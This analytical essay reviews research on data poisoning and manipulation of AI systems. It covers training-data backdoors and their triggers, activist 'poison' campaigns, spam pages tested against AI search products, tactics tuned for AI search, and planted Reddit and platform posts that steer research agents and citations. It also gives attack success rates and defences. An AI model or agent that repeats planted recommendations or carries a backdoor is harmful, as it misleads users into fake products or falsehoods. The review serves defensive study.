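Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need to catch nearly every poisoned document. Judging by the table, a mediocre filter would probably be enough against someone who can place only a few hundred pages. But even one that catches 99 percent may not be enough against someone with software that posts on many sites, because writing 25,000 documents costs very little.

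Finding any filter that catches poison at these rates is harder. Graf and colleagues tested rewriting training documents with a language model, which removed gibberish attacks, the crudest kind, but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents were ordinary technical prose, so a text filter has very little to detect.

### Defences that do not read the text

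Provenance records show where each document came from and when a crawler fetched it. They do not show whether the document is true, but once a developer has found one poisoned page, they can use the records to remove others from the same source and work out which models trained on them. Graf and colleagues propose giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, filtering comments separately from articles, and comparing snapshots of a page to flag text that visitors have added since the last crawl. Comparing snapshots would miss a site that was false from the start, and giving open pages less weight would also reduce the share of some honest discussion in the training data.

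Almost any limit on one source's share of the training data, a measure similar to counting one vote per domain, would still admit 250 documents. They are 0.000025 percent of a billion pages, and Common Crawl's 2022 allowance for even the lowest-ranked domains would hold all of them. A cap of ten pages per domain would force the attacker to use 25 domains, at a few dollars each, but it would also remove most pages from every large legitimate site in the corpus. An attacker could avoid the cap altogether by posting comments across other people's sites. Limits should work better against campaigns that need tens of thousands of articles to shift a general belief.

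Testing a trained model for a backdoor is hard because testers don't know the trigger. Benchmark scores didn't reveal the poisoning in any of the three studies that checked them. Even a guess close to the trigger may not work. In Souly and colleagues' tests on the 6.9-billion-parameter model, similar phrases sometimes set off the backdoor at first but almost never did after more clean training, while the real trigger kept much of its effect.

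For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend monitoring actions instead. Whatever the trigger, the attack works only if the agent runs the attacker's command, so a developer can confine the agent to an isolated environment, restrict its permissions or require the user to confirm risky steps. This is the most convincing available defence because it requires no knowledge of the poison. It doesn't prevent biased recommendations in written answers, where no single action reveals the attack.

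The remaining option is retraining. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German-switching backdoor, and when the researchers poisoned only the start of a separate model's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. But the agent backdoor survived an entire clean post-training process, and TechSpot reports that further instruction training did not repair Alber and colleagues' medical models. Retraining from scratch works if the developer has found and removed the poisoned documents, but this still depends on detection and costs much more than demoting a page in a search index.

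Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because attackers must commit to their documents before defenders inspect the data and the model. This order helps defenders against attacks whose general form they already know, but it helps less when the poisoned page looks like any other technical note.

### The activist campaigns of 2026

Some people now openly plant false text. Poison Fountain, the service whose output Zhang and colleagues ran through corpus filters, launched in January 2026. Landymore (2026) quotes its website in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". A source told The Register that its members work for major American AI companies. By August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing movement to damage future models.

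The best-known success affected a live answer. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group with 46,000 followers spread the false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, 2026. For a time, the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary repeated the story to people who asked whether he was dead. The answer appears to have been corrected since. Reddit has left the group alone because it regards the posts as obvious satire.

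DuckDuckGo's software almost certainly found the posts, or pages that repeated them, while answering, rather than learning the story in training, although AdNews describes the model as having absorbed it. The posts named a day in June, the article appeared on August 19, and a new training run usually takes longer than that to reach the public. In another example, from Wilkowski's *AI poisoning* (2026), Google's AI Overviews, which also draw on retrieved pages, still presented an invented cat in a top hat that spoke Cantonese as real in February.

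There is much less evidence about training. Zhang and colleagues found deliberately false documents in Common Crawl and one nonsense page in FineWeb, so some of this material reaches archives and corpora. The reports on these campaigns don't include an example of a model that became worse because of it. Claims about the Pravda network of pro-Russian sites also lack this evidence, since a chatbot that repeats a false story may have looked it up rather than learned it in training.

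Asking a model the same question with its search tool switched off would often show whether a false claim came from a retrieved page or from training. If the claim disappears, it came from a retrieved page. If it remains, the model may have learned it in training or may be guessing, and to be sure, researchers would have to compare the model with one trained without the suspect documents.

The 250-document finding is less useful to these activists than it may seem, because it applies to a narrow response to a phrase found almost nowhere else. The invented cat had no competing text. But bad code meant to make a model worse at programming in general competes with all the working code in its corpus, and the story of Trump's death competes with every later report of something he did.

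## A thousand search spam pages tested on AI search products

An AI search product fetches pages when someone asks a question, so researchers can enter a query for which a spam page ranks well on Google and see at once whether the page reaches the answer. In *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,000 spam pages and reported that AI search products kept out 99.78 percent of them. They then built 450 sites to test whether tactics designed for AI search would get through more often.

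### Choosing the pages

The researchers, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, started with 11,800 search terms. They took 2,499 from earlier studies of illegal goods and services and 9,301 from popular searches on Google Trends between November 2024 and April 2025. They entered each term on Google, saved the top 50 results, and used software to look for five tactics: cloaking, keyword stuffing, link farms, redirection and semantic confusion. "Redirection" means exploiting a weakness in a reputable site so that it forwards visitors to the spammer's page. "Semantic confusion" means placing an advertisement for something illicit inside copied, legitimate text so that the page as a whole looks harmless.

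The software found 1,602 pairs of a search term and a spam page. They came from at most 590,000 results (11,800 × 50), so the paper's figure of over 500 million must be a mistake. The researchers kept 200 pairs for each tactic, or 1,000 in all, some of which are probably mislabeled. When they checked 100 flagged pages per tactic by hand, 99 of the redirection pages were labeled correctly, but only 77 of the semantic confusion pages were. At the error rates found for each tactic, about 112 of the 1,000 pages would be mislabeled.

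The team ran each search term three times on each of nine products, for a total of 27,000 requests. ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Komo are commercial services, and the other five are open-source programs that the researchers ran themselves. They left out Google's AI Overviews, which did not appear reliably enough to test. The team counted a spam page as successful if the final answer linked to it.

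### Where the spam pages dropped out

A page could fail at three stages. The product might not search at all, it might search without finding the page, or it might find the page and not link to it. On average, these stages blocked 15.7, 98.2 and 85.2 percent of the pages that reached them. The share that got through all three is

(1 − 0.157) × (1 − 0.982) × (1 − 0.852) = 0.843 × 0.018 × 0.148 ≈ 0.0022

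or 0.22 percent. For 1,000 pages, a typical product would run 843 searches, find about 15 of the pages and link to two.

This calculation hides large differences between products. It also combines averages from different groups of products, since ChatGPT and Gemini do not show which pages they retrieve, so the 98.2 percent excludes them. Chen and colleagues give percentages for each product, which can be used to calculate how many of the 1,000 pages got through.

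| Product | Terms for which it ran no search | Spam pages retrieved | Spam pages linked in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 75.8% | Unknown | 0 |
| Gemini | 16.3% | Unknown | 2 |
| Perplexity | 4.6% | 17 | 6 |
| Komo | 4.2% | 49 | 16 |
| Open WebUI | 8.1% | About 35 | 0 |
| Khoj | 30.9% | 3 | 0 |
| Storm | 0% | 2 | 1 |
| Perplexica | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT Researcher | 1.4% | About 40 | 0 |

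That makes 25 successes in 9,000 attempts, or 0.28 percent, which is close to the published figure. Sixteen of them were on Komo, which had about 201,000 visits a month when the researchers collected their statistics, compared with 5.9 billion for ChatGPT. Very few people would therefore have seen those links.

Semantic confusion produced 15 of the 25 successes, cloaking five, link farms four and redirection one. Keyword stuffing produced none, and none of the seven products with visible retrieval found a stuffed page. Semantic confusion probably did best because most of the text on such a page is genuine, so software that compares meanings finds something relevant in it. The ranking of the other tactics is uncertain because the numbers are small.

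Other research supports the result for keyword stuffing. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, describes the experiment that gave generative engine optimisation its name. The researchers gave a model five pages and measured how much of the answer came from each, giving more weight to earlier passages. Stuffing a page with keywords lowered its share from 19.3 to 17.7 percent, even though the page did not have to be retrieved first.

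### How much of this is defence

Every page in the sample had already succeeded on Google, so Google's score is zero by design. Chen and colleagues conclude that AI search products "significantly outperform traditional search engines" at resisting spam, but their test cannot show this. If they had collected spam pages from Perplexity's answers and looked for them on Google, Google would probably have seemed resistant too, because any two search systems return different pages. A fair comparison would need spam pages collected from both kinds of system.

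Most honest pages would also have gone unlinked in this test. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search products with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries and found that the AI answers linked to 4.3 pages on average. Even if all of those pages came from Google's top 50 results, an answer would link to only 8.6 percent of the 50. The products linked to far fewer of the spam pages, 0.28 percent, so they may well be filtering some of them out. Measuring how much they filter would require a matching sample of honest pages from the same Google results.

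ChatGPT got a perfect score largely because it often didn't search. It ran no search for 75.8 percent of the terms. In 30.6 percent of those cases it refused for safety reasons, and in the other 69.4 percent it mistook the term for a statement instead of a request to look something up. Even for the harmless trending searches that produced the link farm and keyword stuffing pages, it ran no search more than 60 percent of the time. A person who wanted an answer would have rephrased the question. Martinez cites a study of Swiss queries by Schulte and colleagues in which ChatGPT ran no search in 57.8 percent of attempts, so it often skips searching in general, which happens to keep spam out.

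Khoj and Perplexica did well partly because their models invented web addresses, which seldom lead to real spam pages. More than 60 percent of the links they gave on trending queries were unreliable for this reason.

A preference for established sites would be a more useful defence, but studies disagree on whether AI search products have one. Chen and colleagues found that most products favoured highly ranked domains, and that ChatGPT's share of links to such domains was nearly 50 percent higher than Google's. Zhang and colleagues found that AI search products favoured less popular domains than Google and Bing did, and were no better on measures of credibility or security. The two teams used different queries and product versions, which may explain the disagreement. Even where the preference exists, it gives manipulators a reason to post on reputable sites.

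How well the last stage filtered out spam depended partly on the subject matter. On the seven products that reveal which pages they retrieve, illegal sites' share of the links in answers was on average 75.3 percent lower than their share of the pages retrieved. Models are trained to avoid promoting illegal drugs or pornography, but that training doesn't cover a misleading comparison of hearing aids. A test that relied heavily on illegal searches therefore probably overstates how well this stage would catch ordinary commercial spam.

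### Rewritten queries as an accidental defence

Eight of the ten products that Chen and colleagues surveyed rewrite a user's question before searching. For example, a product might change "cheap hearing aids no prescription" to "affordable over-the-counter hearing aids". A spam page optimized for the original wording may not rank at all for the new one. The products' developers rewrite questions to improve search results, so any protection against spam is a side effect.

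To measure the effect, the researchers sent the rewritten queries back to Google, and the spam page no longer appeared in 98.16 percent of cases. They also compared queries using an edit distance that is 0 for identical queries and approaches 1 for queries that share almost no text.

| Edit distance between original and rewritten query | Spam pages that Google still found |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | 9.5% |
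| 0.1 to 0.2 | 9.6% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5% |

Changing a letter or two in a query made nine in ten spam pages disappear, a surprisingly large drop that wording alone may not explain. The pages may have fallen in Google's rankings between their collection and the second search. The cloaked pages that Wang and colleagues tracked in 2011 often dropped out of the top 100 within a day. Chen and colleagues do not report how many pages Google would still have found for the original queries, so it is unclear how much of the loss is due to rewriting. The difference between small and large edits is better evidence of the effect of rewriting, since the pages in both groups had time to lose rank.

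The way the pages were selected also makes query rewriting look more effective against spam than it is. The researchers took each page from the results for one exact query, so the sample will include many pages that ranked well only for that query. Rewriting would hurt a spammer less if their pages ranked for dozens of related phrases, especially on products that turn one question into several searches.

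Query rewriting should still make spamming harder, because many products hide the rewritten query and it can change from one attempt to the next. Martinez reports that Grossman and colleagues found that minor rewordings changed the sources in AI Overviews more than those in ordinary search results. A spammer targeting AI answers therefore has to cover a range of wordings, with no stable ranking to check for any of them.

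### Tests of newer systems

Chen and colleagues tested ChatGPT with GPT-4o mini and Gemini with Gemini 1.5, both models released in 2024. They also ran GPT-4o mini inside all the open-source programs. Later writers have still treated the result as a general fact about AI search. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026), for example, cites research showing that retrieval removes classical black-hat SEO, but that manipulation aimed at the model that writes the answer still works.

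Two security tests from 2026 examined what AI products return when people ask ordinary questions. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports on 2,905 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of large banks and retailers. The answers contained 20,706 links, of which 0.28 percent were malicious. Because each answer had about seven links, a larger share of answers, 1.7 percent, contained a malicious one. In one case, the first link in a Copilot answer led to a fake Wells Fargo login page. Perplexity returned more malicious results than the other three.

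Shopping questions produced far more bad links. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company Podqi asked chatbots about 151 brands and found risky shops in 15 percent of Perplexity's answers, 8 percent of ChatGPT's and 4 percent of Gemini's. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) gives the total number of answers as 6,795. Of the answers that included a risky shop, 57 percent recommended it and 9 percent warned against it. Questions about smaller brands were more likely to bring up risky shops, perhaps because fewer genuine pages compete with them.

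The match between Netcraft's 0.28 percent and the 25 successes in 9,000 is a coincidence. Chen and colleagues counted how many known spam pages got through, while Netcraft and Podqi counted how many answers contained a bad link. A product could block 99.78 percent of spam pages and still include spam in many of its answers if there were enough spam pages for each question. The two companies' figures are a better measure of the risk to users, but neither company explains how the sites got into the answers. Some sites may have used link farms or stuffed pages, and others may have been the closest match for a brand name.

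Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 newer models by inserting manipulated pages into their search results. The models recommended the manipulator's choice in 13.4 percent of cases on average, ranging from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Text hidden from human readers, a relative of cloaking, succeeded in at most 2.4 percent of cases on average, while several fake sources that appeared to agree succeeded in 24.8 percent. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) likewise found that ten models became less robust overall as planted evidence became more elaborate.

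These experiments assume that the manipulator's content has already been retrieved, but the retrieval stage stopped most of the spam in the thousand-page test. Of the spam pages that were retrieved, Perplexity linked to six of 17 and Komo to 16 of 49, or about one in three for each.

### Seven tactics designed for AI search

For their second experiment, Chen and colleagues created nine groups of 50 promotional sites for invented brands of one type of product. Seven of the groups each had a different change. One contained wordings that an AI product might use when it rewrites a question, and another had paragraphs half the usual length. The others had extra links between the sites, more images, deeper levels of headings, more detail about the product with irrelevant sections removed, or a question-and-answer format. The last two groups, used for comparison, were plain promotional pages and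 pages that used semantic confusion, the old tactic that had done best.

The researchers asked each AI product ten times for recommendations and told it to search only their own domain, which kept the fake brands out of other people's results. ChatGPT and Gemini would not open the sites, which left seven products. The published percentages are each group's share of all appearances by the 450 sites. Because there were nine groups, a tactic with no effect would get about 11.1 percent. The table shows five of the groups, and its second column gives the smallest number of appearances that fits the percentages.

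| Product | Appearances in answers | Plain page | Semantic confusion | Predicted queries | Short paragraphs | Deeper headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 8 | 0% | 0% | 25.0% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Komo | 41 | 2.4% | 0% | 26.8% | 41.5% | 0% |
| GPT Researcher | 37 | 0% | 0% | 24.3% | 59.5% | 0% |
| Perplexica | 31 | 19.4% | 0% | 0% | 51.6% | 6.5% |
| Khoj | 85 | 15.3% | 1.2% | 16.5% | 22.4% | 30.6% |
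| Storm | 221 | 14.0% | 0.5% | 16.3% | 8.1% | 19.9% |

Open WebUI retrieved some of the sites but linked to none. Short paragraphs did best on four of the six other products, and predicted queries beat the plain page on five. But Perplexity's 37.5 percent may represent only three appearances, and each product's ten answers are not independent, since the same site can appear in several. Across all products, short paragraphs account for 22 percent of appearances, predicted queries for 17 percent and plain pages for 12 percent, although more than half of all appearances come from Storm.

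Netcraft writes that these tactics "double the rate at which manipulated content reaches answers". The comparison is with a plain promotional page, in a test where 450 fake sites competed with each other. Pages with short paragraphs had more than twice the plain page's share of the lists of retrieved pages on five of the seven products, and pages with predicted queries did on four. These results don't show how often such a page would beat real competitors on the open web, or how much better it would do than the thousand spam pages.

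Predicted queries probably worked because they undo the protection that query rewriting gives. Language models tend to rephrase questions in similar ways, so one model can predict another's wording. The researchers generated the predicted queries with GPT-4o mini, which they had also used in the open-source programs in the first experiment. If those programs used it to rewrite queries here too, the predictions had an unusual advantage. However, the tactic also did well on Komo and Perplexity, two separate commercial services.

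Short paragraphs may help a page get retrieved because many retrieval systems split pages into passages and compare each with the query. A passage on one point usually matches a question about that point more closely than a long passage that covers several. Under term frequency, an older measure, four matching words give a 40-word passage a score of 0.1 and an 80-word passage 0.05. Modern systems compare meanings as well as words, but unrelated material can still weaken a match. A short paragraph is also easier to quote in full, which may be why the tactic's share grew between retrieval and the final answer on four products.

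Other experiments offer more support for including predicted queries than for using short paragraphs. Martinez concludes that relevance to the query is the most reproducible influence on what AI search uses, and a page that contains the search wording is relevant in this sense. He cites a study of 252,000 trials in which changes to formatting alone had weak effects. In another test, which included retrieval from 171,003 documents, rewriting the body of a page to suit AI answers made it about 9 percent less likely to be among the top 20 documents retrieved. Short paragraphs might therefore help a page that a product has already found without helping the product find it.

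Chen and colleagues suggest that AI search products look for pages that match their rewritten queries too closely, and check whether a site behaves consistently across different searches. The first check would be hard to apply without false positives. A hospital page that answers patients' questions about hearing aids will naturally word the same question in many ways, and it may well use short paragraphs. Search engines could penalise a hidden list of keywords because it was useless to readers, but pages built for AI search can be readable.

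## Planted posts on trusted sites, from comment spam to AI citations

Someone who wants to influence an AI answer can do it without having their own website. They can comment on a Reddit thread, edit a Wikipedia article or open an account on a publishing platform, and their text appears on a site that search engines already rank well and AI products cite. Blog spammers got links the same way in the early 2000s, and search engines responded in 2005 by no longer counting those links in rankings.

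### Comment spam and the nofollow label

Spammers began by filling the guestbooks of personal websites with links to their own pages, according to *Spam in blogs*. In 2003 they moved on to blogs. The comment was often just "nice website", because the spammer only wanted the link.

Google's *Preventing comment spam* (2005) announced that blog software would add the label rel="nofollow" to the code of every link that a visitor posted, and that Google would give labelled links no credit when it ranked pages. Readers could still click on the links. Yahoo and MSN Search supported the label, as did the makers of WordPress, Blogger and other blog programs, so most bloggers didn't have to do anything.

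The software developer Simon Willison welcomed the idea because it aimed to make comment spam less profitable. But in *rel="nofollow"*, Willison (2005) also passed on fellow blogger Mark Pilgrim's correct prediction that spammers would post anyway in case they hit an undefended site. Automated posting costs almost nothing, so a spammer gains little by checking which blogs use the label.

Two studies found large amounts of blog spam several years later. Bursztein, Lam and Mitchell (2009), in *TrackBack Spam Abuse and Prevention*, collected almost 10 million samples from a single year-long campaign that abused trackbacks, the automatic notices that tell a blog when another blog has linked to it. Abu-Nimeh and Chen (2010), in *Proliferation and detection of blog spam*, classified about a million comments from the second half of June 2009 and found that more than 75 percent were spam. Their data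 came from a spam-filtering service, whose customers' blogs may not be typical. Neither study compared blogs with and without the nofollow label, so it is unknown how much spam there would have been without it. Google closed comments on its own blog for webmasters in 2019 because most were off-topic or spam, according to Search Engine Land's *Nofollow couldn’t save the Google webmaster blog from comment spam*.

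Bloggers used other defences to keep spam off their pages. In *Can Comment Spam Be Stopped?*, Seltzer (2005) wrote that making visitors type the text shown in a picture had largely stopped spammers on his own blog, though Abu-Nimeh and Chen note that such tests also discourage honest commenters. Filtering services looked for links that appeared in comments on several blogs. This worked well against mass-posted links, but Abu-Nimeh and Chen found comments that blended into a discussion harder to detect. Posts written to influence AI answers usually blend in too, and they don't need a link.

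Wikipedia is a better example of what the label could achieve. The English edition dropped nofollow in November 2005 and restored it in January 2007 because of a contest among search optimisers, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *SEO's Force Wikipedia to Add Nofollow Back To Wikipedia Links* (2007). After that, a planted link brought no lasting reward and benefited a spammer only if readers clicked it before a volunteer removed it. *Link Spamming Wikipedia for Profit* (2011) found that existing spammers got few views because volunteers were diligent, but estimated that a campaign designed to exploit the delay before removal could be profitable.

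### Why text has no equivalent label

A link is a separate element in a page's code, so a search engine can leave it out when PageRank adds up links and still show readers the whole page. Planted text can't be separated this way, because the words a model reads in a comment are the manipulator's message. Those words may also be the reason the product fetched the page.

A site could still mark which passages its users wrote, and an AI company could have its model give those passages less weight. But a model that ignored them would lose the experience of ordinary customers, which may be the best source on, for example, how to cancel a broadband contract. If the model still used some of them, it would have to assess each post, and a well-written fake might pass.

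The mark would also have to reach the model. Many AI products turn pages into plain text or read only the short snippet a search engine supplies, and either step can remove the mark. In 2026, a team at Cornell Tech tested three open-source research agents, none of which filtered the content within a page. Once an agent had retrieved a Reddit thread, it processed a stranger's new comment the same way as the rest of the discussion.

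### The same editable pages for many wordings

In the Cornell Tech study, *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) put 176 questions to three deep-research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The agents searched Google and used GPT-4o mini to write their reports. The questions covered 11 topics, such as brunch in Detroit, antivirus software and dating apps for divorced men over 50. The researchers chose topics where people value other users' advice and manipulation could be profitable, so their results are not representative of AI questions in general.

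Between 17 and 23 percent of the pages that the agents retrieved came from eight platforms where users post, and more than half of those were on Reddit. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved the same page from one of these platforms for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions that compared two vacuum cleaners.

However, the 176 questions are 16 original questions and ten rewordings of each, so the 11 vacuum cleaner questions are all versions of one question. The recurrence shows that a manipulator doesn't need to guess a user's exact words, which weakens the accidental protection that query rewriting gave against old search spam. It is weaker evidence that one page can influence answers to different questions on a subject.

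Commercial agents varied widely in how often they cited the eight platforms. Across the same questions, 12.1 percent of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations led to those platforms, compared with 0.4 percent (three of 748) for OpenAI's Deep Research. An agent can apparently write reports while citing almost no user posts, although it may have read posts it didn't cite.

### What 13 added words did

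Zhang and colleagues simulated all their edits, leaving the live pages unchanged. For each agent and topic, they chose the user-posted page that the agent had retrieved most often. Whenever that page came up in a search, their software added to its snippet a sentence of about 13 words recommending an invented product or business. Experiments on live pages can mislead real readers and anger the people who maintain them. In 2010 a researcher planted links on Wikipedia to measure how many readers saw them, clicked and bought something. He then had to explain his motives to its community newspaper, The Signpost (2010).

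| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure: runs in which the agent received the added sentence | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Reports that named the invented product, among exposed runs | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Reports that named the invented product, among all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

The last row is the product of the other two. For Co-STORM,

0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307

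According to the paper's abstract, 38 to 51 percent of reports cite the planted text, but the paper's tables show that this range refers to mentions in exposed runs. Someone who asked one of these questions would have seen the fake recommendation 22 to 37 percent of the time. Altering three pages per topic raised this to between 33 and 46 percent.

The agents' designs affected the results. Co-STORM added every retrieved snippet to its notes. OmniThink, the hardest agent to influence, kept only the three passages closest in meaning to each section of its report. Results also varied by subject. In exposed runs, Co-STORM recommended a fake roadside assistance company 67 percent of the time and an invented cryptocurrency 30 percent of the time. The researchers suspect the model was more likely to discount claims about an unknown currency.

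The main test favored the attacker by always including the planted sentence in the search snippet. The search engine selects the roughly 25 words in a snippet, and it would often leave out a new comment at the bottom of a long thread. Another test instead added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, again on three pages per topic. The planted text made up at most 3.9 percent of what the agents retrieved, yet 18 to 31 percent of all reports named the invented product. Reddit normally blocks these agents from downloading threads, so the researchers used an archive. This test more closely resembles the situation of a commercial product that can read whole threads.

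Zhang and colleagues later tested Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from real Reddit posts about supplements and similar substances. The agent received the planted text in 21.5 percent of runs and named an invented compound in 10 percent. When it received the text, it named the compound 46.5 percent of the time, almost as often as in the main test. The overall rate was therefore lower than in the main test mostly because the agent received the text less often, probably because the real questions differed more from one another than rewordings do. The 10 percent figure is likely a better estimate of how often one planted text would work across a broad subject.

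Stronger models may resist manipulation better than GPT-4o mini. The 13 newer models that Chen, Ren and colleagues tested recommended the manipulator's choice less often, but GPT-4o mini was tested with different questions and attacks, so the difference in results does not measure how much models have improved.

### Defences for research agents

Zhang and colleagues tried blocking the eight platforms, which prevents the attack on those platforms. Co-STORM then used 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, but by the researchers' own measure, the average quality of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. However, a language model gave the scores, and the researchers doubt that the scores capture what was lost. They think the scores mainly reflect how well the underlying model writes, and a fluent report can score well without any first-hand experience. A better test would ask people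 who needed the advice to compare reports made with and without the blocked platforms.

Blocking also misses small forums not on the list. It seems most worthwhile for medical and financial questions, where official sources are plentiful and a bad recommendation can do the most harm. Users would probably lose more from blocking when they ask about local restaurants or customer service problems.

Fluency tests failed to detect the planted text because it tended to be smoother than real posts. The researchers compared 300 ordinary snippets with 300 that contained planted text, using three automatic measures of how predictable the wording was. A filter that rejected odd or clumsy writing would have discarded genuine posts first. Rejecting smooth writing instead would not help much, because even the best measure rated the planted snippet as smoother than a genuine one in only about two-thirds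 of random pairs, compared with half by chance.

Comparing finished reports also failed to detect manipulation. A manipulated report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on related questions were to one another. This is unsurprising, since adding one recommendation leaves most of a report unchanged. A company running a live product also wouldn't have a clean report to compare against.

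A language model could instead check each retrieved post for signs of promotion. Zhang and colleagues estimate that checking only user-posted pages would increase the number of model calls by 7 to 11 percent, and checking every page would increase it by 33 to 61 percent. They did not measure how many planted posts such a check would catch or how many honest recommendations it would remove. It could mistake honest recommendations for promotion, because a customer who liked a restaurant may praise it in much the same words as its owner.

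### Real posts and live AI products

The Cornell Tech study simulated its edits, so it could not test whether a commercial product would find and cite a new post. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Liu, Hong and colleagues at Fudan University tested this by publishing real posts. They studied ten AI search products, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Google's AI search and six Chinese services.

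They first asked each product the same 120 questions in March 2026, about half in Chinese and half in English. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains. Some products depended heavily on a few sites. The 20 most-cited domains received 70.8 percent of the citations from Baidu's Wenxin, but only 20.5 percent from DeepSeek. On average, eight of a product's ten most-cited domains let ordinary users publish, although professionals may have produced many of the pages cited on them.

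The researchers then tried to open three accounts on each of 22 publishing platforms and to publish up to 20 harmless posts from each account. Fifteen platforms had low or medium barriers to both registration and posting, and 18 published posts within minutes or with no visible review. Anyone with an email address could register on Reddit, but posting there was harder because communities required karma, a score based on other users' votes, and often deleted posts.

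In April the team published 27 articles on three subjects across nine platforms that the AI products often cited. Each article contained made-up names and figures so that the researchers could recognise its content in an answer. Within seven days, eight of the ten products cited an article about an invented engineering concept. Articles on the other two subjects were much less successful.

| Subject | Products that cited an article | Later answers with a citation | Later answers that repeated a made-up detail |
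|---|---|---|---|
| Invented engineering concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Whether AI will replace junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The percentages include only answers from the day a product first cited an article on that subject onward. Over the full week, 17.5 percent of 1,004 answers cited one of the articles and 7.5 percent repeated a planted detail. Citing an article often had little effect on what the answer said. Existing pages about junior programmers probably reduced the influence of the planted ones, whereas the engineering concept was a data void, a subject with no other coverage.

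Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ten more invented subjects, including a snack shop, a television show and a theme park, and published three posts on each. For nine of the ten subjects, at least one product cited the posts. None cited the posts on the tenth, a storage box, apparently because the products misread its name. Of 2,100 answers, 32.4 percent cited a post and 28.8 percent repeated a planted detail. This is good evidence that ordinary posts can quickly become the source for an answer when nothing else covers the subject, but not that they can displace well-known hearing aids from a list of recommendations.

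The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. For each of five little-visited travel destinations, the team published one article on a platform that AI products often cited and a matching one on a platform they seldom or never cited. The article on the often-cited platform appeared in answers first every time. On the other platforms, it took at least 20 posts to get noticed, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog received no citations within a week. On Sohu, a large Chinese publishing platform, an invented subject with 20 articles received 128 citations and one with a single article received 24, though the subjects also differed. Similarly, in earlier search engine spam, one link from an important page could be worth as much as thousands of farm pages.

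### Differences between Chinese and English products

A post that influences one AI product may never reach another. More than 90 percent of the sources that Qwen and Wenxin cited had Chinese titles, while about three-quarters of those that ChatGPT and Google cited had English titles. The average overlap between two products' top 20 domains was 0.201 (the number of domains on both lists divided by the number on at least one), which corresponds to six or seven shared domains. All 572 citations of Reddit came from four products.

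Several Chinese companies run both an AI product and large publishing platforms. Baidu's Wenxin gave 24.4 percent of its citations to sites Baidu owns, and ByteDance's Doubao gave 25.9 percent to sites ByteDance owns. Each share was nearly 14 times what the same sites received from other products. The study does not explain the preference. It gives manipulators an obvious place to post, but these companies could also compare account records with citations and stop citing a suspicious account at once. OpenAI, by contrast, can't see Reddit's account records unless Reddit shares them.

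The differences between products also limit how far Zhang and colleagues' results apply to China. They worked in English with Google results, in which Reddit supplied most of the editable pages. A defence that blocked Reddit and Wikipedia would do almost nothing to protect Wenxin.

### A campaign for $14

To see whether marketers already sell this service, Liu and colleagues paid a GEO company $14 to promote an invented research topic. The company delivered 13 public posts on five Chinese platforms within 28 minutes of payment. An hour after delivery, Doubao cited one of them, on Sohu, and repeated its made-up details. None of the ten AI products had these details before the purchase. This was a single purchase on a topic without competition, so it doesn't measure how often such services succeed.

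The posts came from older accounts that had written about unrelated kinds of business. Four appeared on Toutiao, a platform the researchers had rated as hard for newcomers because it requires a certificate and 1,000 followers. Barriers against new accounts offer limited protection from a company that controls established ones. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for accounts that suddenly change subject, near-identical posts on several platforms, and very new posts that AI products cite within hours. They did not test how well these signs would work, and an honest company announcing a product could also show some of them.

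English-language marketers use similar methods. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* describes companies that combine AI writing tools with bought Reddit accounts, originally to rank well on Google. AI answers have given them another reason to do it.

### Volunteers and the cost of moderation

Moderators can remove a planted post before an AI product reads it, but many are unpaid. In June 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, said sellers of peptides and hormone treatments were planting posts there to influence chatbots. "Companies are using us for AEO," they wrote, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. AEO, or AI-engine optimisation, is another name for GEO.

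The moderators responded by banning new standalone posts on both subjects and confining discussion to weekly threads, as Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026) reports. The ban also stopped honest members from starting their own discussions. It may not be enough, because a seller can still comment in a weekly thread, and the edits Zhang and colleagues simulated were additions to existing pages. Their study did not measure how long planted posts survive moderation.

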